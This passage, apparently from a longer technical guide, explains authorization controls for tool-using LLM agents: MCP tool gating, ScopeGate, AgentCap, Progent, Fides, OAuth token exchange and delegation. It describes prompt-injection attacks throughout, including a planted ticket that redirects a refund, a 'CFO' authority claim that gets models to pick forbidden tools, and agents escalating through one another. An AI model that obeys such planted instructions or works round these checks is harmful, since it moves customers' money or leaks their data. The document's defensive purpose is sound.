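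A correct list can also go out of date. MCP's July release requires servers to state how long a client may keep a tool list, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog. If, at 10:00, the company removes the billing agent's right to use `get_refund_status`, the agent may still have the tool on a list it received at 9:55. Only the check at the time of the call applies the new rule immediately.

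Jausovec treats the check on each call as the security boundary. He suggests three tests after every rule change: inspect the filtered tool list, call a permitted tool, and try to call a hidden one directly.

### Can a prompt do the proxy's job?

A company could instead list the permitted tools in the agent's instructions. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compares this approach with a proxy that hides tools. Uppala built a registry of 507 tools from services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, and tagged each with a subject area such as payments or analytics. An agent was authorized to use the tools in one area.

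Uppala then wrote 200 tasks to test whether agents would use a tool from another area. In a quarter of them, the user asked for the forbidden action directly, and in another quarter the user only implied it. In the rest, the user either claimed special authority or followed a harmless request with a forbidden one. In the first condition, the model saw between 71 and 182 tools from both areas and had no guidance. The second condition added a prompt that listed the permitted tools and prohibited the others. In the third, the proxy showed the model only the permitted tools.

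| Model | No guidance | List in the prompt | Forbidden tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The percentages show how often each model selected a forbidden tool. The first column is the least informative, since nobody had told the models which tools were forbidden. With the list in the prompt, Llama mostly complied, while Qwen still chose a forbidden tool in more than a third of the tasks. When the request only implied the forbidden action, the list didn't help Qwen, which chose a forbidden tool 58% of the time with the list and 52% without it.

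Claims of authority worked best on Claude Haiku 4.5, which selected a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without guidance and in 22% with the list. In one unguided example, a user told an analytics agent, "I'm the CFO", and demanded an urgent $5,000 refund, and the model selected Stripe's refund tool.

The zeros in the last column would be the same for any model, because a model that has to choose from a list can't choose a tool that isn't on it, but they do depend on what counts as forbidden. Uppala's proxy grants access by subject area, so a payments agent could see every payments tool in the registry, much as billing can reach all six tools on the payments server under the network rules.

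The middle column probably overstates how often a deployed agent would break its instructions, because Uppala forced the models to choose a tool for every task. When the right tool was forbidden, a model could only break the rule or pick a permitted tool that didn't fit. In a second experiment, Uppala let the models decline to use a tool and gave them 100 requests that their permitted tools couldn't satisfy. With only the list in its prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99% of them. The tasks were different, but this suggests that the forced choice caused some of Haiku's violations in the first experiment. All three models are also small by current standards, and larger ones may follow such a list more closely. An operator would still have to measure this for each new model, whereas the proxy's rule doesn't depend on the model.

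Hiding tools had mixed effects on legitimate work. On 140 permitted requests, Qwen's success rate fell from 59.3% with all tools visible to 48.6% with the filtered list, while Llama's rose from 73.6% to 82.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below 20% in every condition. The proxy didn't refuse any permitted call, so Uppala attributes the differences to how the models chose from the changed set of tools. Teams that shorten their agents' tool lists should therefore test whether the agents still finish their work.

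Hiding a tool that an agent needs can also lead it to call an unsuitable one. When Llama saw only its permitted tools, it still called a tool in 71% of the requests that those tools couldn't satisfy. After a timeout, the billing agent might call `issue_refund` again because it can't check the refund's status, and the tool rule would allow the call.

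## Checking arguments and combinations of calls

The tool rules let the billing agent call `issue_refund`, and an attacker may need nothing more. Suppose the tool takes an optional `destination`, so that customers with expired cards can receive their money elsewhere. A stranger opens a ticket saying that order A-1042 arrived broken and that the refund should go to account `acct_999`. The billing agent then proposes this call:

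```json
{ "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "A-1042",
                 "amount_cents": 4000,
                 "destination": "acct_999" } }
```

The proxy forwards the call because tool gating only decides which tools an agent may call, regardless of the arguments. Blocking this refund requires per-call authorization, which decides whether to allow a specific call based on its argument values and context.

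### What agent frameworks check by default

The library that runs an agent's loop may not catch such a call. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public source code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. By default, none of the three has a check that compares the model's argument values with a policy before the tool runs and that fails closed, meaning it refuses the call if anything goes wrong.

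LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually validates the format of the arguments, and runs the tool. Developers can add a human approval step, but they have to set it up themselves. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit limits the available actions, and a restricted API key can narrow them further. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards the amount, customer and payment that the model supplied. A format check wouldn't catch a wrong account such as `acct_999`, because the name is well formed.

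The audit covers specific versions of the public code and excludes Stripe's remote MCP server, which may have its own checks. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't report the gap as a software vulnerability because these libraries leave authorization to the developer.

### ScopeGate's checks on one refund

Mellafe Zuvic's answer is ScopeGate, a decision function that runs between the model and the tool and doesn't use a language model. With a 100-dollar ceiling, and a policy that sends refunds only to the original card, it would check the billing agent's calls like this:

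| Check | Rule | Example of a refused call |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The policy lists the tool | A call to correct a balance by hand |
| Allowed values | `destination` is `original_card` | A refund to `acct_999` |
| Money ceiling | The amount is a finite number from 0 to 10,000 cents | 14,000 cents for a coat |
| Idempotency key | Trusted code has attached a key | A refund without a key |
| Default deny | Every earlier check passed without an error | Arguments that crash the check |

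The stranger's refund fails the second check. ScopeGate only checks that an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a server recognize a repeated request, is present, so the payments server still has to compare the key with earlier ones. Together, these steps prevent an agent that repeats a refund after a timeout from paying twice.

An early version of the money check wrongly accepted `NaN`, a special value meaning "not a number", because `NaN` is never greater than the ceiling. The current version requires a finite number within the range, so it rejects `NaN`.

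The allowed values must never come from a model, even indirectly. If the billing agent looked up the customer's account and supplied that account as the expected destination, ScopeGate would be comparing the model's output with itself.

A fixed list works for destinations but not for order numbers, which change all day. To check `order_id`, the proxy could call an authorization service that fetches the order and compares its owner with the customer who was logged in when the ticket arrived. ScopeGate's published algorithm has no such lookup. It also checks each refund separately, so ten refunds of 90 dollars would all pass if each had a key.

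In a demonstration with a simulated merchant system, LangChain ran a call that changed the merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and ScopeGate refused the same call. ScopeGate also refused all 48 calls in a fixed set of bypass attempts using tricks such as invisible characters and look-alike letters. In another test, a language model received the reason for each refusal and tried again, for 40 rounds. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate blocked all of them. ScopeGate did not refuse any of ten legitimate requests.

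These results are encouraging, but one author wrote both the control and its tests, the payments were simulated, and an attacker with more than 40 rounds might get past the control. Mellafe Zuvic says the same function could run in a sidecar or gateway, but tested it only inside the application.

The paper's attack rates count attempts, so a trial is a success when the model proposes the forbidden call, even though the test environment blocks it. On this measure, 12 low-cost models averaged 60.3% and 15 flagship models 18.9%. The rate also varied with the wording of the attack. Mistral Large attempted the forbidden action in 2.7% of trials after a crude instruction, and in 45.9% when the text presented the action as necessary for the user's task. An attacker writing a refund ticket would probably use the second approach.

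### AgentCap's token for a single call

ScopeGate needs little information about what the agent did earlier. AgentCap, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe, keeps a record of each session and requires a signed capability token for every call. A wrapper around the agent's tools sends the proposed call to a policy engine. If the engine approves, it issues a token, and a gateway in front of the tool server verifies the token before forwarding the call. A token for a refund would have these 13 fields, shown with example values:

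```yaml
token_id:       7c1e
agent:          billing
action:         write
resource:       payments/refunds
intent:         refund_order
session:        ticket-5581
trust_score:    0.8
issued:         10:42:07
expires:        10:42:37
call_budget:    1
prerequisites:  [get_order]
deny_groups:    [financial_write]
audit_record:   log-90317
```

The gateway checks the token's signature, expiry time and remaining budget, and whether anyone has revoked it. It also confirms that the token's agent, action and resource match the call. A budget of one prevents a second refund with the same token, but the agent can request another token. A daily limit on refunds therefore needs a separate counter.

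None of the fields contains the argument values. The policy engine examines the arguments before it issues the token, and the design relies on the wrapper to send the same ones afterwards. If the agent's own code held the token, it could get approval for an ordinary refund and then change the destination. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes IntentFlow, a system that prevents this. It computes a cryptographic hash of the approved tool and arguments, then compares it with the actual call just before the tool runs.

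### When AgentCap issues a token

A tool call must meet seven conditions. The tool must be in the policy's catalog, the agent must not be suspended, and the agent's trust score, which falls after suspicious behavior, must be high enough. The other four conditions concern declared intent, prerequisites, forbidden combinations of calls, and where the arguments came from.

The model declares an intent by choosing from a short list of purposes, and the policy lists which purposes each tool may serve. The declaration stops the agent from reusing a token for a different declared purpose and gives investigators a record of what the agent claimed. It doesn't prove why the agent is making the call. A billing agent that follows the stranger's ticket will declare `refund_order`, just as it would for a genuine refund.

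A prerequisite is another permission the agent must already hold in the same session. For example, billing needs a valid `get_order` token before it can get a refund token. The `get_order` token shows that billing had permission to look up an order, but not that it looked up A-1042.

Rules against forbidden combinations prevent an agent from holding two permissions that are dangerous together. Suppose the billing agent could issue refunds and also change a customer's payout account. An attacker could have it change the account and then issue a refund to the account on file, and each call might look normal. A policy that forbids holding both permissions would block the refund.

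For provenance checks, the policy marks certain arguments as sensitive and labels each data source as trusted or untrusted. AgentCap records the values each source supplies and refuses a sensitive argument if its value comes only from untrusted sources. If `acct_999` appears only in the ticket's text, the engine refuses the refund. It would accept the account if the trusted task description also contained it.

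This is a problem for the refund system because the task comes from a customer, who may be the attacker. If the company labels the ticket trusted, the check accepts `acct_999`. If it labels the ticket untrusted and marks `order_id` as sensitive, a genuine order number that appears only in the ticket also fails the check.

The company needs a trusted source other than the ticket. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) allows a sensitive argument to come from the user's request, an authenticated source that the request names, or protected fields in the user's own records. For refunds, the company could accept only order numbers from the logged-in customer's purchase history. It should compare the whole value, as ROPE does. Otherwise `A-104` would pass if the history contained `A-1042`.

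### How AgentCap performed

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates banking, travel, Slack and office work, and pairs ordinary tasks with planted instructions to make 949 attacks. InjecAgent adds 1,054 attacks that try to cause harm directly or steal data. In these tests, an attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the attacker's action. Clean tasks are those without an attack.

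| Model and benchmark | Attack success without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Change in clean-task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 33.23% | 0% | −7.2 points |
| GPT-5.4, InjecAgent | 11.95% | 0% | −5.9 points |
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 45.63% | 5.09% | −3.1 points |
| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 23.24% | 8.63% | −11.7 points |

The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o succeeded for three reasons. Some only tried to change the agent's written answer, which doesn't involve a tool call. Others changed an argument that the policy hadn't marked as sensitive. In the rest, the policy had marked the argument, but the attacker's value arrived through a field that nobody had labeled as untrusted. A company could fix the last two problems by correcting its policy, if someone noticed the omission.

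Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies themselves from the benchmarks' tools and task descriptions, then left them unchanged during the tests. A team writing a policy for an unfamiliar system would probably miss more. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran each configuration only once, so the results don't show how much the rates vary between runs.

AgentDojo may be too easy for some models. *APPA* (2026) leaves the benchmark out because frontier models resist its attack templates without any defense. GPT-5.4 was still vulnerable to a third of the attacks here, but it ran with reasoning effort set to none. An attack rate near zero is therefore weak evidence that a defense works unless the rate is also given for the same model, settings and attacks with the defense off.

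### Letting a model write the policy

AgentCap depends on policies that people write in advance. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model write a policy for each task. The policy lists permitted tools and conditions on their arguments. An ordinary program then checks every call against the policy and refuses any that no rule allows.

For a refund, the model might initially allow `get_order` and `issue_refund` for order A-1042, with the refund limited to 100 dollars. If the lookup shows that the customer paid 40 dollars, the model can lower the limit to 40. However, the model also reads untrusted text as it works, and an attacker might use that text to make it add a permission.

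Progent uses a solver, a program that can prove logical statements, to compare the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that the old policy allows, and A(P′) the set that the new one allows, Progent applies the change automatically only if

```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

The new policy can't allow any call that the old one blocked. Lowering the limit from $100 to $40 meets this condition. Allowing a second order doesn't, so that change needs approval from a person or a preset rule.

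With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, even with every policy expansion approved automatically. The initial policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, and human review of the initial policy and each expansion reduced it to zero. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so reviewers would have few to approve.

Other researchers found that Progent blocked more legitimate work than its own tests suggest. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran it with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, where it completed 68.04% of tasks without attacks, compared with 78.35% for AgentCap. Its policies often accepted only the argument values that the model had anticipated. Ma and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that requires agents to change their plans during a task. Progent completed 6.7% of tasks without attacks, compared with 46.7% for an undefended agent.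 Both groups were presenting competing systems.

Progent also assumes that the user's request is harmless. In the refund system, a malicious ticket could influence the first policy, which takes effect without review by default. The company could instead generate the policy from the verified order and customer records, but then it could fill in a fixed template and wouldn't need a language model.

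### Tracking data through the agent

The provenance check in AgentCap is a limited form of information-flow control, which labels data by its source and keeps the labels attached as the system uses the data. Fuller versions change how the agent plans. According to Ma and colleagues, CaMeL turns the user's request into a program and records the source of each value the program handles. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes this as isolating control flow from data flow. The request determines which steps the agent takes, and the text the agent reads later supplies data for those steps.

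Microsoft's Fides, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present, gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label says whether the data is trusted, and the confidentiality label says who may read it. A combination of data is untrusted if any part of it is untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the whole:

```
readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
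```

Suppose support and billing staff may read a ticket, and billing staff and the customer may read a payment record. Only billing staff may then read a summary of both, and Fides can block the summary from being sent to anyone else. It can also block consequential actions, such as refunds, if untrusted data influenced the decision to take them.

Fides can't tell which parts of its input a model used, so it treats the output as if all of the input had influenced it. If the billing agent read one ticket in the ordinary way, its next decision would be untrusted and the refund would fail. Fides avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable that the planning model can't read. A refund could then work as follows:

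1. The tickets server returns the verified customer, an order that the customer selected from a list, and a free-text message. The planning model sees the first two, but only a variable name in place of the message.
2. The planning model asks a separate model, which has no tools, whether the message requests a refund. The answer can only be yes or no.
3. The planning model reads the answer. The policy accepts it because a single yes or no can't contain an account number or an instruction.
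4. The planning model looks up the selected order and requests the refund.

An attacker might still get a false "yes" from the second model, but couldn't use the message to choose the destination.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the ordinary agent carried out 152 attacks. Fides carried out 21 without policy checks and none with them. Adding the same checks to the ordinary agent also stopped every attack, but its success on clean banking tasks fell from 98.8% to 37.5%. Fides with checks completed 52.5% of those tasks. Many of the failures were intentional, since the tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

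Costa and colleagues labeled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every field these attacks used. A company wouldn't have that advantage against an unknown attacker. The tested version also left out the yes-or-no restriction in the second step.

### When trusted data is still wrong

A value can come from a trusted source and still be the wrong one. For example, the company's customer database is trusted and contains every customer's payout account, so a provenance check may allow the billing agent to pick another customer's account. Ameur and colleagues tested 50 cases of this kind. In one, a user asked for an email to their manager, and the agent chose the legal team's address from the company directory. A check based only on provenance allowed all 50.

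IntentFlow also compares the value with a list of values the user authorized, and it blocked every case. The tests were synthetic, and the researchers supplied the correct list for each task. In a broader test, 24 of 200 attacks got past IntentFlow, all by changing free text such as an email's subject line. The mail agent has the same weakness, because an attacker could use `send_reply` to send a misleading message to the right customer.

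The labels can also spread until they block useful work. Intake reads an untrusted ticket and writes a note, billing reads the note, and the mail agent reads what billing sends. If each agent passes on the label, all three end up working with untrusted data. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied a similar spread of sensitivity labels, known as label creep, in simulated systems of 5 to 20 agents.

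Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly instead of through intermediaries, and when only a few agents had the sensitive tools. Neither change stopped the spread, because the simulation never removed a label. The simulation contained no language model, and it counted tool calls that involved labeled data, not failed tasks.

The refund company can limit the spread by replacing intake's free-text note with a verified order number and a reason chosen from a fixed list. Billing could then process the refund without reading the customer's words.

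### What a proxy needs to remember

These checks differ in how much a proxy has to know about earlier calls.

| Check | Information needed besides the call | Where to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted tool | Caller's identity and the tool rules | Proxy in front of the tool server |
| Amount ceiling or fixed destination | The operator's limits | The same proxy |
| Order belongs to the customer | Verified customer and order record | Authorization service with access to orders |
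| Repeated refunds or a daily total | Earlier keys and amounts | Payments server or a shared counter |
| Prerequisites and forbidden combinations | Permissions held in the session | Shared authorization service |
| Provenance of arguments | Values from earlier tool results, with labels | Gateway that sees all tool calls and results |
| Full information-flow control | Everything the model read, and the hidden variables | The agent's own planning loop |

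The sidecar at the payments server can enforce a ceiling by reading the request body. It can't detect that `acct_999` came from a ticket, because the ticket's text passed through a different sidecar. All of the billing agent's traffic passes through its own sidecar, but the agent may be able to tamper with that sidecar, so a shared gateway is a better place for provenance checks.

The gateway also needs a reliable way to identify which calls belong together. MCP no longer provides a session identifier, so the company has to supply its own, such as a ticket number in a signed token. The agent must not be able to choose this identifier, or it could start a new session whenever the gateway blocked a call for completing a forbidden combination.

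Labels can cover a whole server or a single value. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) labels data according to the server that returned it. A gateway can do this easily, but the verified customer number and the stranger's message would get the same label because both come from the tickets server. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) gives each value a tag with its sources, its trust level and any conditions still to be met. This is more precise but requires keeping more records.

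Even detailed records can fail to trace data through a model. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that a model may rewrite or summarize untrusted text, or use it to choose a later action. If a ticket contains "forty dollars" and the agent requests 4,000 cents, a simple text comparison finds no match. The gateway should treat a sensitive value with no known source as untrusted, although this will also block some correct calls.

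The refund company can avoid much of this work by narrowing the tool. It can remove `destination` from `issue_refund`, so that the payments server always returns money to the original card, and refer customers with expired cards to a person. The server can also check the order's owner, the amount paid and any earlier refund. The stranger's ticket then can't redirect the money, even if the billing agent follows its instructions.

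## Passing authority from one agent to another

The intake agent's declaration doesn't include `issue_refund`, but intake is allowed to send messages to billing, and billing is allowed to issue refunds. If billing does whatever intake asks, intake can refund anyone without contacting the payments server. Billing is then a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, except that another agent is misusing its authority.

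The problem grows with every link between agents. Billing can also message the mail agent, so if agents simply obey each other, intake controls all five declared tools, billing controls three, and the mail agent controls one. That makes nine agent-tool pairs, although the declaration lists only five.

The company can't just close the link, because requesting refunds is intake's job. Someone has to check which customer each refund is for, and the mesh doesn't provide that information. Billing's sidecar can read intake's name when the message arrives. But billing then opens a separate connection to the payments server under its own certificate, and the proxy there logs this:

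```
10:42:07 caller=spiffe://shop.example/ns/refunds/sa/billing
         tool=issue_refund order=A-1042 decision=allow
```

The entry would look the same whether the request began with a customer, a planted instruction or a mistake by the intake agent. The billing agent may be working on several tickets at once, so the proxy can't match its outgoing call to an incoming message. The request therefore has to include the names of the customer and the earlier agents, in a form that the billing agent can't forge.

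### Token exchange, one hop at a time

OAuth's token exchange standard, RFC 8693, lets a service trade the token it received for a new one meant for the next service. A refund could work like this:

1. The customer logs in and opens a ticket. The company's authorization server issues a token with the customer, `customer-311`, as its subject and intake as its audience, the service that may accept it.
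2. Intake sends this token to the authorization server, proves its own identity, and asks for a token for billing.
3. The server checks that the old token was meant for intake and that intake may request refunds. The new token still has the customer as its subject, but names billing as its audience and intake as the actor.
4. Billing makes the same kind of exchange to get a token for the payments server, limited to issuing refunds.

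The last token contains these claims:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub": "customer-311",
  "aud": "payments",
  "scope": "issue_refund",
  "exp": 1791369900,
  "act": {
    "sub": "billing",
    "act": { "sub": "intake" }
  }
}
```

The `act` claim names billing as the agent acting for the customer, and the nested claim names intake as the previous agent. The token expires at 10:45. The payments server can now check whether `customer-311` owns order A-1042. If the order belongs to someone else, the server refuses the refund, even though both agents accepted the ticket as true.

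*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a production gateway that uses this method in front of dozens of MCP servers. Each additional agent adds one level of `act`. The paper reports that the most common configuration mistake is in the third step's audience check. The authorization server must confirm that the old token was issued for the agent presenting it, but teams often configure it to look for the name of the service the agent wants to reach next. Legitimate exchanges then fail, and if a team responds by removing the check, an agent could exchange a token stolen from another agent.

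### AuthBridge, and what the agent still controls

In Red Hat's demonstration system, a sidecar called AuthBridge exchanges tokens so the agent's code doesn't have to. When a user, Alice, asks an agent to summarize a document, AuthBridge intercepts her request before it reaches the agent's service and exchanges her login token for one that names both her and the agent. The agent's service forwards the new token to the document server, which verifies the signature and queries a policy engine to determine whether to open the document.

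The policy engine grants only what both Alice and the agent are allowed to see. Alice belongs to engineering and finance, and the demonstration includes an agent called `reviewer-ops` that covers engineering and admin. Through that agent she could open only engineering documents:

```
{engineering, finance} ∩ {engineering, admin} = {engineering}
```

Kumar and colleagues put the user in `sub` and the agent in `act`, as in the refund token above, while Red Hat's example puts the agent in `sub` and the user in `act`. A payments server that expected the first layout and received the second would look for orders belonging to the billing agent. Services that share tokens need to agree on one layout before they go live.

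AuthBridge is a demonstration, not a supported product, and it leaves the agent's service to attach the right token to each outgoing call. If the billing agent has ten tickets open, it holds ten customers' tokens, and an instruction planted in one ticket might lead it to use another customer's token. The agent's ordinary code should therefore tie each token to its ticket so that the model never chooses which token to use. Even if this fails, the damage is limited to the ten customers whose tickets are open.

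Passing authority is harder when no user is logged in. The gateway that Kumar and colleagues describe makes automated jobs run under service accounts, which carry no user's identity and can't obtain a user's token. This stops a nightly job from impersonating an employee. But if the refund agents ran that way, the payments server could no longer compare the customer with the order. The company could keep a refresh token for each open ticket and use it to obtain new access tokens while the customer is offline, but it would then have to protect these long-lived secrets.

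In a related case, a user is present but the tool runs under a service account, as with the card processor's key on the payments server. Before attaching such a credential, the gateway checks that the user is entitled to use it. Without this check, anyone who could reach the tool would gain all the service account's rights. Kumar and colleagues report no attack tests, so their account is better evidence that companies can run this design than of how well it stops attacks. They found the organizational work harder than the cryptography because every server team had to give up its own login system.

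### What MCP requires

MCP's authorization rules cover the link between an agent and a tool server. They are optional, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), and many servers have gone without. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic that found no authentication on any of about 2,000 MCP servers. A server that does use the rules follows OAuth 2.1, with these requirements in the July 2026 revision:

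| Requirement | In the refund system |
|---|---|
| The client names the server when it requests a token | Billing asks for a token for `payments` |
| The server accepts only tokens issued for it | The orders server rejects billing's payments token |
| The server never forwards the client's token to another service | The payments server uses its own credential at the card processor |
| The client sends a token with every HTTP request, but never in the address | Every `tools/call` carries one in a header |

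Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) allows no exceptions to the ban on forwarding tokens. If the payments server forwarded billing's token, the card processor might treat it as already checked, and its logs could record the refund under the wrong service.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes another confused deputy, an MCP server that connects many clients to an outside service under a single client ID. Suppose the tickets server did this with an outside help desk. A support worker approves the connection once, and the help desk stores a cookie recording the approval. An attacker then registers a client and sends the worker a link. Because of the cookie, the help desk skips the consent screen, and the login code goes to the attacker. The tickets server can prevent this by asking the worker to approve each client separately.

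The rules about scopes, OAuth's named permissions, can lead an agent to request more access than it needs. If a token lacks a required scope, the server returns a 403 error naming the missing scope, and the client may request a new token. That request should include both the new scope and those the client requested before, so an agent's permissions tend to accumulate. A client that gets no guidance on which scopes to request asks for every scope on the server's published list. The company should keep that list short and have its authorization server refuse any scope outside the agent's declaration.

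*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists six refinements in the July revision but no new authorization model. None of the six requires a token to identify agents earlier in the chain of calls. A payments server can therefore follow every MCP rule and still receive a token that identifies only the billing agent that called it.

### AgentCap's rule for delegated tokens

In token exchange, the authorization server decides how much authority each new token carries. An agent can also pass on part of its own authority, provided that the authority can only stay equal or shrink, a property called attenuation. AgentCap, whose single-call tokens came up earlier, has an exact rule for this. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao let an agent derive a child token from a parent token only if

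```
action′   = action
resource′ = resource
budget′   ≤ budget
expiry′   ≤ expiry
depth′    < depth
```

The budget is the number of calls, and the depth is how many more times agents may pass the authority on. A separate policy lists which types of agent may delegate to which.

Suppose a product recall leaves the billing agent with ten refunds to make. It starts a helper agent, which starts a second helper:

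| | Billing | Helper | Second helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | write | write | write |
| Resource | payments/refunds | payments/refunds | payments/refunds |
| Budget | 10 calls | 4 calls | 1 call |
| Expiry | 10:52 | 10:47 | 10:45 |
| Remaining depth | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The second helper can't delegate any further because the next depth would be below zero. If the first helper had tried to give the second five calls, or a token lasting until 10:50, AgentCap would have refused. Both values are within billing's limits, but AgentCap compares each token with its immediate parent.

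When the second helper makes its call, the gateway follows the chain from that helper's token back to billing's. It verifies every signature and comparison, and checks that none of the three tokens has been revoked. Revoking billing's token therefore disables both helpers.

The rule requires actions and resources to match exactly, so Billing can't narrow its token to a single order, even though that would be safer. In the designers' own tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

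Attenuation doesn't solve the problem between intake and billing. Intake sends billing a message, which carries no authority in AgentCap, and billing then requests its own refund token. Attenuation limits the authority an agent can pass on, but another agent can still persuade it to use the authority it has. Preventing this depends on AgentCap checking where the arguments came from, or on the payments server checking that the customer matches the order.

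### Two helpers with the full budget

Billing could also start two helpers side by side and give each a budget of ten calls. Each token is allowed, because its budget does not exceed billing's own. If the gateway counts calls separately for each token, the helpers can make 20 refunds between them, and billing can make ten more with its own token.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't settle whether this can happen. Their gateway checks a token's remaining budget, but they don't say whether a helper's call also reduces billing's budget, and they state no limit on the sum of the helpers' budgets. Prakash states that in AIP, his protocol for agent identity and delegation, a budget is a ceiling written into each token and the verifier doesn't track spending. The software that runs the agents has to enforce any total.

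One remedy is to divide the budget when billing delegates, so that the shares, including whatever billing keeps for itself, add up to no more than the original:

```
budget kept + budget 1 + ... + budget n ≤ original budget
```

Dividing the calls among helpers requires someone to record the shares, since checking one token against its parent can't reveal the others. It also wastes calls if one helper finishes early while another runs out. A single counter shared by all tokens that descend from billing's original avoids this waste, but it has to be checked on every call. For refunds, the payments server is a natural place for the counter because every refund already passes through it.

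### Macaroons, AIP and SAGA

Macaroons are an older way to let the holder of a token narrow it. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, build them from HMACs, short digests that only someone with the right secret key can compute. The payments server starts with its secret key K, and each new condition uses the previous digest as its key:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "token 7c1e")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "tool == issue_refund")
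s2 = HMAC(s1, "order_id == A-1042")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time <= 10:45")
```

The token consists of the four lines of text and the last digest, s3. Billing can add another condition by using s3 as a key, without contacting the payments server. Billing can't remove the time limit, because that would require s2, which nobody can derive from s3. The payments server recomputes the chain from K and checks each condition against the request.

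Only a service that knows K can verify a macaroon. If the proxy is to verify macaroons too, it needs K, and could then create tokens with any permissions. AIP uses public-key signatures instead, so a proxy can verify a chain of delegations without being able to forge one. Birgisson and colleagues give examples of macaroons that limit time and a tool's arguments, although Prakash argues that macaroons can't express either limit.

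In Prakash's tests, AIP rejected all 600 attack attempts (six attacks, each repeated 100 times), while ordinary signed tokens rejected two-thirds. The two attacks that ordinary tokens missed broke rules specific to AIP: a limit on delegation depth and a mandatory written reason for each delegation. The comparison therefore shows what AIP adds but doesn't measure how often real attacks would succeed.

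*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025), designed for agents on people's own devices, controls who may contact an agent but not what that agent does afterwards. Users register their agents with a central service, the Provider, and list who may contact each one. To contact the billing agent, the intake agent requests one of billing's one-time keys from the Provider. The two agents use the key to set up a shared secret, and billing issues intake a token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. They then communicate directly until the token runs out.

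| Method | Verification without a central service | Revocation | When agents need a central service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Yes, with the server's public key | Short lifetimes, or a check with the server | For every new token |
| Macaroons | Yes, but only with the secret key | Short lifetimes, revocation lists, or fresh proof from another service | Not for narrowing a token |
| AIP | Yes, once the verifier has the public key | Lifetimes under an hour; an optional list that no reference software enforces | Not for delegation |
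| SAGA | Yes, by the agent that issued the token | The owner deactivates the agent; old tokens may work until they run out | For registration and each new one-time key |

Local verification makes immediate revocation harder, because a proxy may accept a token that the company withdrew two minutes ago. SAGA limits this delay by giving each token a lifetime and a request limit, but agents then have to return to the Provider more often. Syros and colleagues assume that the Provider follows the protocol, although it may observe who contacts whom. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026), a follow-up, describes the Provider as both the registry and the component that enforces contact policies, so a compromised Provider would undermine both functions.

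The refund company has one cluster and one authorization server, and every refund already depends on central services. Token exchange suits the company best, because it gives the payments server the customer's identity and uses software that many companies already run. AIP and macaroons make more sense when agents must delegate without reaching the authorization server. AIP is especially suitable when the verifiers belong to different companies. SAGA assumes that every agent has a public network address, which a closed cluster is meant to avoid.

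### Harm from agents that each stay within bounds

A leak can occur even if no agent passes on any authority. Suppose an attacker opens a ticket about a late parcel and adds that ticket 5570, which belongs to another customer, contains the background. Intake reads ticket 5570 and copies the other customer's address into its message to billing. Billing passes the message on, and the mail agent includes the address in its reply:

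```
10:42:07 caller=intake tool=read_ticket ticket=5570       decision=allow
10:42:19 caller=mail   tool=send_reply  to=customer-311   decision=allow
```

Both decisions match the declaration. The proxy at the tickets server can't check where the text will go, and the proxy at the mail server can't check where it came from. Attenuation doesn't help either, because the agents passed on data but no permissions. Prakash lists cooperation between agents that stay within their granted permissions among the things AIP doesn't prevent, though AIP's record of delegations may help investigators afterwards.

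In Help Net Security's *Zero trust AI agents demand a different kind of security*, Chris Webber of the security company Teleport argues that companies should set limits for groups of agents, because actions that are acceptable individually can be destructive together. He sells products for this and gives no test results, but the two log entries illustrate the point well enough.

AgentCap can search a policy for such paths before anyone deploys it. Its analyzer looks for agents that could have access to sensitive data and a channel to the outside at the same time. For a customer-service policy with eight permissions, it checked all 28 pairs of permissions. The policy prohibited six of the pairs, and the analyzer found no route for data to escape. It also found that conflicting rules had made the tool for deleting customers unusable.

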